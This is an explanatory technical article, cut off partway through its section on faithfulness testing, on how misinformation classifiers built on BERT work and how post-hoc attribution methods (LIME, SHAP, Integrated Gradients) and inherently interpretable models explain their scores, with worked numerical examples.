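# Explaining Neural Misinformation Classifiers: Post-hoc Methods and Inherently Interpretable Models

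## What a misinformation classifier decides and what it means to explain it

A misinformation classifier is a model that takes a text and returns a probability that the text is false or misleading. Social media platforms use such models because people post far more than anyone could check by hand. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute this probability using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A model is a black box if its computation is too complex for a person to follow, or if its owner keeps it secret. A black box returns only a score, so neither the moderator who receives the score nor the person who wrote the post can tell whether it rests on a sound reason or on a coincidental pattern in the training data.

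The two main remedies are to compute an explanation after training or to build a classifier whose workings a person can read. Judging either one requires knowing what the classifier computes, which is much narrower than the word "misinformation" suggests.

### From a post to an action

A classifier might receive this invented post: "Doctors confirm it!! Sip hot water every 15 minutes and the virus washes into your stomach." A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Many classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021), BERT has a list of about 30,000 tokens and accepts at most 512 at a time. Developers often cut off the rest of a longer article. The program may split a rare word into several tokens,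 so anyone who later wants a score for that word has to combine the scores of its pieces.

In the base version of BERT each token becomes a list of 768 numbers, and these lists pass through 12 transformer blocks. Each block updates a token's numbers by mixing in information from the other tokens, so that "washes" near "virus" ends up with different numbers from "washes" near "dishes". BERT also puts a special marker at the start of every text. The 768 numbers at that position after the last block, written *h*, stand for the whole post. A final layer multiplies *h* by a table of weights *W* to get one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the formula:

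p(c | h) = softmax(Wh)

With two classes, this equals 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* is the raw score for "misleading" and *b* is the raw score for "not misleading". If the hot-water post gets 2.1 and 0.3, the difference is 1.8 and the probability of "misleading" is 0.86. None of the 768 numbers in *h* is labeled with a concept, such as "medical claim" or "missing source", that a person could look up.

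The weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, BERT learns to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. In the second, called fine-tuning, the developer supplies labelled examples and adjusts all the weights, both BERT's and *W*, to raise the probability of the correct label. Neither round rewards the model for choosing the correct label for a good reason.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the platform acts. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 1% of them are misleading, and at a threshold of 0.8 the classifier flags 90% of the misleading posts and 5% of the rest. It then flags 9,000 misleading posts and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. A threshold that suits one mix of posts can also fail on another. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) trained a simple classifier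 on some news topics and tested it on others. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, was 0.81, compared with 0.99 in an ordinary test. When Verma matched the proportions of true and false articles, F1 rose to 0.94, so most of the loss came from the changed mix and a threshold that no longer fitted it.

What happens to a post above the threshold depends on policy. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that makes the prediction and a separate system that deletes the post, demotes it (shows it lower in people's feeds) or sends it to human reviewers. For misinformation outside the United States, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works* (April 2025 version), a post that the technology predicts to be misinformation may be temporarily demoted before anyone reviews it. Independent fact-checkers then rate the post. A rating of "False"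 or "Altered" cuts its reach sharply, "Partly False" cuts it less, and "Missing Context" mainly adds a notice.

The human part of this arrangement may shrink. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes, in which users write the added context, in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checking, against the advice of its own oversight board. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) also describes plans for "AI-first enforcement" wherever its new systems have consistently done better than the old ones in testing, though people will still make the most complex and consequential decisions.

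A user who asks why a post lost its audience is asking about a score, a threshold and a rule, but methods for explaining classifiers deal almost entirely with the score.

### Where the labels come from

The meaning of a classifier's score depends on how "misleading" was defined in the training data. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) sorts datasets by whether experts judged a single claim, a whole article, or a publisher. Labels for single claims are the most precise and the most expensive, but they tend to leave out opinion, speculation and other unverifiable texts, which make up a sizeable part of what people post. Publisher ratings are cheap because one rating can label thousands of articles, but those labels are correct only if every article deserves its publisher's reputation. Experts also disagree about what misinformation is. Some datasets count satire and propaganda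 as misinformation, while others exclude them.

Fact-checkers work slowly and concentrate on stories that attract attention, which is why Nørregaard (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, argued for publisher-level labels and drew them from eight sites that assess news outlets. These labels are noisy when applied to individual articles. The *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) automatically matched medical articles with claims that fact-checkers had already judged. Among the matches from reliable sources, 17% came out as false and 20% as true. The matching also makes mistakes, so these figures do not measure how often reliable outlets err, but they suggest that a publisher's rating should not be treated as a verdict on one article. Claim labels have problems too. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) collected 75 datasets, examined 45 closely, and found that most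 datasets contain examples that are ambiguous or otherwise impossible to assess for truth.

ISOT, a widely used dataset, labels articles "real" or "fake" according to their source. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) reports that the 21,417 "real" articles all come from Reuters and the 23,481 "fake" ones come from websites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. A model can therefore do well on ISOT by recognizing the publisher's style. A feature like this, which predicts the label in a dataset but has no bearing on truth, is called a shortcut, and Verma's tests indicate that models do use this one.

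### Wording and the world

Even with perfect labels, a text-only classifier could not always tell whether a claim is true, because it sees only the text and truth also depends on the state of the world. "The minister resigned this morning" may be false on Monday and true on Tuesday, but the classifier returns the same score on both days. Pretraining does leave some facts in the weights, and a large model may well have learned that hot water does not wash away a virus. But those facts stop at the date of the training data, and the classifier cannot check newer ones.

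An article's wording can reveal little about whether it is true, as Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They took articles from *The New York Times* and reversed some of the statements by deleting a "not" or "no" in one place and adding a negation in another, which made the content false without changing the style. They trained a strong neural detector on examples of this manipulation. It reached 53% accuracy when two negations were changed, barely better than chance, and 65% when six were changed. Meta describes the same difficulty in practice, giving the example of a false health headline that became accurate after two small word changes. For this reason, the company generally does not attach a fact-checker's notice to posts that make a similar claim in different words.

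Wording is still somewhat useful for spotting false posts. They may well be more sensational than true ones, and a score can sensibly move a post up a fact-checker's queue. But the link between style and truth is loose. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites an earlier result by Potthast and colleagues, in which style separated extremely partisan writing from mainstream writing fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but identified fake news poorly (0.46). The same paper points to a growing body of work in which detectors, both fine-tuned classifiers and large language models given the task as a written instruction, often use linguistic form as a proxy for truth. Other systems look beyond the text. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, list methods that follow how a story spreads, assess its source,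 or check its content against reliable references. Mohseni, Ragan and Hu (2019), in *Open Issues in Combating Fake News*, call detection without such a check an incomplete solution.

So a score of 0.86 for the hot-water post means that the post resembles texts labeled "misleading". The advice is false, but the score does not establish that.

### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate procedure to explain a trained classifier's prediction without changing the classifier. The explanation is often an attribution, which gives each word a score for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Some procedures get their attributions from a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier, often only on texts similar to the one being explained.

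An inherently interpretable model is built so that a person can read the steps leading to its prediction. It might first select a rationale, a passage of the input that serves as the basis for the prediction. Or it might have a concept bottleneck, a layer of named properties such as "cites no source" through which every prediction must pass. The simplest example is logistic regression on word counts, which Verma used. It has one weight per word or word pair, multiplies each weight by how prominent the term is in the text, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone can look up how much a word such as "confirm" contributed. But Verma's model has up to 50,000 terms, too many for a person to keep in mind at once, so even this kind of model is interpretable only to a degree.

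The same model shows the difference between local and global explanation. A local explanation covers a single prediction, for instance that "confirm" added 0.4 to this post's raw score. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs, as the full list of weights does for logistic regression. Generalising from local explanations to a global one is risky in a neural network, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. "Confirm" may raise the score of a health post but have no effect on the score of a football report.

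The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for inherently interpretable models over post-hoc explanations of black boxes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against accepting the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" without testing it, and they want the same tests for both approaches. The tests should measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can have either one without the other.

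Suppose a second model, trained on fact-checkers' articles, writes this under the hot-water post: "Flagged because drinking water does not remove a virus from the throat." The explanation is medically sound. A developer then deletes "Doctors confirm it!!" and the score falls from 0.86 to 0.20. When the developer restores the phrase and replaces the hot-water advice with correct advice about washing hands, the score stays at 0.85. The classifier was responding to the opening phrase, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg single out such text generators because training on human explanations makes their output convincing without guaranteeing that it is faithful.

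Reading an explanation more carefully cannot reveal that it is unfaithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think a yes-or-no standard is unworkable, since any explanation simpler than the computation loses something, so they ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

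### Why this score, and why is the claim false?

The sentence about water and throats also fails because it explains why the claim is false, not why the model returned 0.86. In the definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes from the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, faithfulness concerns the model's decision process, which is different from giving correct arguments for the task itself.

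The difference between asking why a post is false and asking why a classifier gave it a particular score is clearest when the classifier is wrong. If it gives a true post a score of 0.9, there is no falsehood to explain, but the score still has an explanation, which a developer needs more in this case than in any other. Conversely, a fact-checker's article can completely refute the hot-water advice without mentioning a classifier.

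The research literature uses "explanation" in two senses. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, mean a system's "reasons for their predictions", while Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, mean justifications for a verdict on a claim. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) makes a useful distinction between good evidence, which helps to produce a correct verdict, and a good justification, which reflects the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is correct. The two kinds of explanation can coincide when a system retrieves documents and actually bases its verdict on them. Even then, the survey adds, a list of retrieved documents does not explain how the system used them. A text-only classifier retrieves nothing, so a faithful explanation of its score can at best identify which parts of the wording affected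 it.

### Who asks

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that the most common users of explanations in organisations were engineers debugging their own models. A developer who learns that "Doctors confirm" strongly affects the score can search the training data for the phrase, find that it occurs almost only in articles from three bad websites, and collect better examples. An explanation used for debugging must be faithful, but it hardly matters whether it is plausible, and one that looks absurd may be the most useful.

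A moderator reviewing a flagged post may have only a minute to decide how far to trust the flag. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes the aim of explanation for decision-makers in general as appropriate trust. If the explanation shows that only the post's tone raised the score, the moderator can discount the flag, but still has to find out whether the claim is true. Professional fact-checkers want help with both judging the flag and checking the claim. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) found that the fact-checkers they interviewed needed explanations that trace the model's reasoning, point to specific evidence and make uncertainty visible.

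A person whose post has been restricted by a platform wants to know whether to correct it or appeal. A list of word scores would do little to help them correct the post, but it might help them win an appeal if it showed that the classifier had reacted to exclamation marks. They mainly need to know which statement is at issue, which rule it broke and what evidence there is against it. EU law already requires platforms to give some kind of reason. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) groups affected people with the organisations that represent them and the staff who handle their complaints.

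Auditors, including regulators and outside researchers, care less about any single post than about whether the classifier treats small publishers or one political side more harshly over thousands of decisions. To find out, they need global explanations and enough access to test whether those explanations are faithful. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality and accountability auditors require may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. Showing users which phrase triggered the classifier can also help propagandists evade it, because they learn which phrase to drop.

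## How LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score words

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are widely used methods for computing attributions. Anyone who can send texts to a classifier and read its scores can use LIME or SHAP. Integrated Gradients also requires the classifier's weights, so an auditor who sees only a platform's scores cannot use it. The three methods can give different attributions for the same prediction because each defines a word's contribution differently.

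To see how the methods differ, suppose a classifier gives the post "Shocking garlic cure" a misinformation score of 0.90. Each of the three words can be kept or hidden, which gives only eight combinations, so the classifier can score them all. S stands for "shocking", G for "garlic" and C for "cure".

| Words present | none | S | C | G | S, C | S, G | C, G | S, C, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
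| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

On its own, "shocking" raises the score by 0.20 and "cure" raises it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.70.

The simplest way to score the words is to remove one at a time and record how far the post's score falls. Removing "shocking" lowers the score by 0.50, removing "cure" lowers it by 0.60 and removing "garlic" lowers it by 0.10. These drops add up to 1.20, although the whole post scores only 0.80 more than an empty one. The sum is too large because "shocking" and "cure" raise the score mostly when they appear together. Removing either word removes this joint effect, so the method counts it twice.

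### LIME fits a line to masked copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME builds a surrogate model around a single text. A program makes thousands of copies of the text, choosing at random how many words each copy keeps and which ones, and the classifier scores every copy. The program then gives each copy *z* a weight according to its similarity to the original *x*:

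π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

*D* is a distance that grows as more words go missing, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, the program fits a linear function *g*, which has a starting value and one coefficient per word. To get *g*'s prediction for a copy, one adds the coefficients of the words it contains to the starting value. The fit makes the following sum as small as possible, where *f* is the classifier's score:

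Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Each word's coefficient is its attribution. To keep the explanation readable, Ribeiro and colleagues let only a fixed number of words have nonzero coefficients. They choose those words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the function using only the chosen words.

If all eight versions of the garlic post have equal weight, each word's coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. For "shocking" that is 0.575 − 0.200 = 0.375. "Cure" also gets 0.375, "garlic" gets 0.075 and the starting value is −0.025. The line therefore predicts 0.80 for the full post, which the classifier scored 0.90, and a negative probability for the empty post.

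LIME's weights make the linear model fit the original post more closely. Suppose the full post has weight 1, the two-word copies 0.5, the one-word copies 0.1 and the empty copy 0. The coefficients become 0.467 for "shocking", 0.533 for "cure" and 0.100 for "garlic", and the prediction for the full post improves to 0.886. "Cure" now ranks above "shocking", although the classifier has not changed. The parameter σ controls how local the explanation is, so a user who keeps the default leaves that choice to someone else.

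The coefficients also change somewhat with each new random set of copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined such sources of uncertainty and concluded that users should not overlook them. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing the user the result. The LIME software returns R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. A high R² is only partly reassuring, since the equal-weight line for the garlic post has an R² of 0.88 but leaves out the pairing between "shocking" and "cure".

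LIME can still expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. In one message, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The model had learned to use header words as a shortcut, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

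### SHAP averages over every order

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", scores words using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If the words are added to an empty post one at a time, each word can be credited with the change it makes to the classifier's score. This change depends on the order in which words are added, so a word's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

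| Order of arrival | "shocking" | "cure" | "garlic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, C, G | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| S, G, C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| C, S, G | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C, G, S | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| G, S, C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| G, C, S | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.067 |

Every row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too. For a text of *M* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is:

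φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ]

The sum runs over every set *T* of the other words, and |T| is the number of words in it. The fraction containing factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *T* are added before word *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave an argument for this particular average. They considered all explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number per feature, a family that includes LIME's, and asked for three properties:

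- Local accuracy: the starting value and the attributions add up to the classifier's actual score.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a word's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other words are present, its attribution does not fall.

For a given way of hiding words, only the Shapley values have all three properties. How strongly this favors using them depends on how desirable those properties are. Even if they are desirable, three numbers may not be enough to describe the classifier.

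The formula also becomes unusable very quickly. Three words require eight scores, but thirty words require more than a billion. One solution is to draw a few hundred orders at random and average over those. Lundberg and Lee found a more economical one, Kernel SHAP, which uses LIME's linear fit with a different set of weights. A copy that keeps *k* of the *M* words gets this weight:

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

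"M choose k" is the number of ways to pick *k* words out of *M*. For the full post and the empty post, the formula divides by zero, which makes their weight infinite and forces the line to pass exactly through both scores. With three words, the other six versions all get a weight of 1/3. The fit therefore differs from the equal-weight fit only because the line must give 0.10 for the empty post and 0.90 for the full one, which changes the coefficients from 0.375, 0.375 and 0.075 to the Shapley values. In longer texts, Kernel SHAP gives large weights both to versions that keep almost all the words and to versions that keep almost none, whereas LIME favours only versions close to the original.

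Some models' Shapley values can be computed without sampling. If the features are independent, a linear model's Shapley value for a feature is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Verma used logistic regression on word counts, so a developer could apply this formula to the model's raw score and read the attributions almost directly from the weights.

For neural text classifiers, the SHAP software also has a faster method that arranges words in nested groups. According to the SHAP documentation, this method returns Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but take the grouping into account. The two are equal for linear models. A "SHAP value" shown for a BERT classifier may therefore not be a Shapley value, even without sampling error.

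### Integrated Gradients adds up small changes

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) started from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one input number changes slightly. A gradient takes little compute but can miss inputs that affect the score. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit for a score that it alone produced. Classifiers flatten in a similar way when they are nearly certain. With two classes, the probability *p* changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) as the gap between the raw scores grows, which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999.

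Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole route from a baseline *x′*, an input meant to carry no information, to the real input *x*:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

*F* is the classifier's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the method multiplies it by the distance from the baseline to the input. In the flat-function example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input gets the full credit of 1.

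In a text classifier, the input numbers are the values in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first transformer block. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero baseline. With this baseline, every embedding is halved at α = 0.5. The method gives one attribution per input number, so a developer usually adds up each token's 768 attributions.

A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated it to within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The attributions should add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. If they don't, developers need more steps. This check does not show whether the baseline was a good choice. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one with a score near zero, because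 if a classifier returns 0.10 for an empty input, the attributions leave that 0.10 unexplained.

The straight path used by Integrated Gradients is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that attributions along other paths keep the method's main mathematical properties, except possibly symmetry, which requires that two inputs with identical roles and values get the same attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only single path that guarantees symmetry.

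The eight scores for the garlic post do not determine its Integrated Gradients, because the route passes through half-faded words that the table does not cover. If the classifier scored those points by averaging the eight scores, weighting each by the chance of getting that set of words when each word stays with probability α, the result would equal the Shapley values. Real networks need not blend scores this way, so the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, since that input is the smaller one along the whole route. The Shapley value gives each input half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

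### A list of scores cannot hold an interaction

The methods that the eight scores do determine give these results for the garlic post:

| Method | "shocking" | "cure" | "garlic" | Starting value | Prediction for full post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one word at a time | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | none | none |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.80 |
| Linear fit, nearer copies count more | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.100 | −0.214 | 0.886 |
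| Shapley values | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The most important fact about the classifier is that "shocking" and "cure" raise its score far more together than separately, and none of these rows shows this. With "garlic" hidden, adding both words to the empty post raises its score by 0.70, while their separate effects add up to 0.30. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.40.

Computing the Shapley values more accurately would not recover the interaction from the list. A second classifier could start at 0.10 and always add 0.367 for "shocking", 0.367 for "cure" and 0.067 for "garlic", whatever else is in the post. It would have the same Shapley values as the first classifier and the same scores for the full and empty posts, but it would give "shocking" alone a score of 0.467 instead of 0.30. A moderator could not tell from the list whether they were using the first classifier,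 which has a strong interaction, or the second, which has none.

The list can mislead anyone who uses it to predict the effect of an edit. Suppose the platform acts on scores above 0.50 and the post's writer deletes "shocking". Subtracting the word's Shapley value from the original score of 0.90 suggests a new score of 0.533, which is above the threshold, but the classifier returns 0.40. A program could report a separate number for every pair of words, but a thirty-word post has 435 pairs, and larger groups can interact as well. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

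In *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found a related limit when they compared LIME with Integrated Gradients on BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT that they had trained on Brazilian news labelled true or fake. Neither method could express features such as an article's length, its grammar or the kinds of organisation it mentions, because both score only words. The methods also sometimes disagreed about which label a word supported. In one article that the classifier had correctly labelled real, LIME scored "Lupa", the name of a fact-checking agency, as evidence that the article was real, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence that the article was fake. Such a disagreement does not show which method, if either, is right.

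### Masked sentences are unlike the training data

LIME and SHAP score words using the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, which are unlike anything a person would write. The page *black box text classifiers*, from the documentation of ELI5, a Python library that implements LIME's approach, shows a typical masked copy that begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". The classifier has to return a probability for this fragment even though its training data contained nothing similar. If the score falls, the missing words may have been real evidence, or the classifier may be reacting to the broken grammar.

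Vicentini and colleagues' experiments suggest how large the second effect can be. Two of their classifiers scored above 99% on complete articles, but their accuracy fell to about 50% on articles without numbers or common function words such as "of" and "the". LIME often removes more of the text than this when it makes its copies.

The way words are masked also affects their scores. By default, the LIME software removes every occurrence of a word at once, so its score cannot show whether the word mattered in the headline or in the last line. For classifiers that use word order, such as BERT, the documentation recommends a setting that scores each position separately and replaces the removed word with a nonsense placeholder. The SHAP software inserts the tokenizer's own mask marker, or an ellipsis if there is none, and can merge a run of hidden tokens into a single marker. In theory, SHAP should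 instead average the classifier's score over all plausible ways of filling the gaps. Integrated Gradients does not delete words, but its all-zero baseline does not correspond to any text either. Sundararajan and colleagues admit this but argue that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with fluent text. For each copy, a program decides which words to keep, and a large language model must keep those words exactly and replace the rest. Half of the replacements should leave the prediction unchanged, and half should push it towards another label. The program then fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, using only 20 copies. An earlier method, LLiMe, let the language model paraphrase freely, which made it hard to tell which change had moved the score.

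Mihaila and colleagues tested five methods on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts: film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. None of the tasks involved misinformation. They scored how well each method ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
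|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (grouped words) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three tasks, but the table overstates its advantage. LIME's score of 0.255 on one task is far below the 0.5 or so that noise alone would give. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, higher than any score in the table, so the low score has a systematic cause, possibly a mismatch in the sign of the scores. The reported 135% improvement over LIME on that task is therefore weak evidence that fluent replacements help. LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients is much smaller, and on a second measure that gives more weight to precision, Integrated Gradients did better on film reviews (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly better on hateful posts.

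Agreement with human annotators also measures plausibility. Mihaila and colleagues describe their results as evidence of fidelity, but annotators should disagree with a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a shortcut. They tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they left out its errors, where a developer most needs a faithful explanation.

With fluent replacements, the new score reflects the added words as well as the missing ones. For example, the program might keep "cure" and the language model might turn the garlic post into "Approved leukaemia cure". The results also depend on which language model is used. Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, the result for film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578, below that of Integrated Gradients.

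### Words and tokens

LIME hides whole words, so BERT's splitting of words into tokens does not affect LIME's attributions. Integrated Gradients scores tokens, so researchers have to choose how to combine those scores into one score per word. Vicentini and colleagues gave each word the highest score among its tokens. If a word's two tokens score 0.30 and −0.20, the highest score is 0.30, but the sum is 0.10. Only summing ensures that the attributions still add up to the change in the classifier's score.

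Vicentini and colleagues also found LIME easier to read, partly because it highlighted fewer words. Integrated Gradients coloured almost every word, often in similar shades. LIME's readability here comes from a limit on the number of words shown and does not indicate that it explains the classifier better.

### Thousands of calls for one explanation

The LIME software makes 5,000 copies of a text by default, so explaining a prediction takes about 5,000 classifier calls. The platform imagined in the previous section flagged 58,500 posts a day. Explaining every flag would add more than 290 million calls to the one million needed to classify all the posts. Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 steps, though computing a gradient takes more computation than computing a score.

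LIME-LLM reduces the number of copies to 20 but adds the cost of using a language model to write them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 150 explanations took just under 58 minutes, or about 23 seconds each. Mihaila and colleagues have not tested it on long documents, which would include most news articles.

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) scores the words of a new text without making copies of it. It first runs LIME or SHAP on 400 sentences per class and saves the word scores. It then trains a small neural network to predict those scores from numbers the classifier has already computed, which are the final list for each word and the list *h* that stands for the whole text. The network transforms both lists, and the similarity between the results becomes the word's score. A new text therefore needs only one pass through the classifier and a small extra computation.

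Two of the four tasks in the PLEX evaluation were fake news detection, one of them about COVID-19. On the general fake news task, LIME and SHAP took 37 seconds to explain a text of about 30 words with 4,096 copies, and 117 seconds with 8,192. PLEX took 2 seconds, making it about 58 times faster at 8,192 copies, and it used about 2,400 times less computation. The gap was smaller with 256 copies of a ten-word text, where LIME and SHAP took 5.4 seconds and PLEX took 1.25. Preparing PLEX took about seven hours when LIME supplied the scores, and the time saved at 4,096 copies would make up for this after roughly 720 texts. A platform would probably have to repeat the preparation whenever it retrained its classifier, because retraining would change the numbers PLEX uses as input.

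PLEX gives up some accuracy for its speed. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but their detailed results for emotion classification show lower agreement. PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. A moderator shown PLEX's top three words would therefore often see a different set from LIME's. PLEX also learns to imitate another explanation method, so even a perfect imitation would reproduce that method's errors.

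### Displaying the scores

Readers cannot use a correct attribution if they cannot tell which word it belongs to. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examines the charts that LIME and SHAP produce for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The scores were correct, but the charts printed letters in the wrong order and, in the three languages that use Arabic script, broke the joins between them.

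To measure the damage, Zia and Malik took 200 words per language from explanations of hate speech and offensive language classifiers, drew them as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. The error rate is the number of character corrections needed, divided by the length of the word. With Matplotlib 3.10.8, the plotting library used for the charts, Urdu had the highest rate, at 0.979, and the other three languages ranged from 0.820 to 0.842. A common workaround that rearranges the letters before plotting lowered the rate to about 0.01 for Arabic and Persian, but the rate for Urdu was still 0.998.

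Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed the default display for Arabic and Persian and greatly improved the other two. It also broke the workaround, because the library now reverses text that the workaround has already reversed. Error rates with the workaround rose to between 0.815 and 0.981, without any warning to the user. Zia and Malik's own display software gave the same results under both versions, with error rates of 0.013 for Arabic and 0.361 for Urdu. The Urdu figure is about as low as the recognition software could reach on that script. The corrected charts still run from left to right. The study had no human readers, so it does not show how much better people understand the corrected charts.

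Zia and Malik used simple classifiers that work with whole words. A BERT classifier can split words into fragments, which have no correct written form of their own in Arabic script because letters change shape according to their neighbours. No plotting library can fix this, so a chart of token scores would have to combine the fragments and their scores into whole words to be readable.

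## Testing whether word scores match the classifier

"Shocking garlic cure" has only eight versions, so a reader can check an attribution by hand. Longer posts have far too many, so researchers test a few consequences of the attribution instead. If a method ranks certain words highest, hiding them should lower the classifier's score, and keeping only those words should leave the score almost unchanged.

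### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures that became standard. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. For a text *x*, a set of top-ranked words *r*, and the classifier's probability *f* for the class it predicted, the measures are:

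comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

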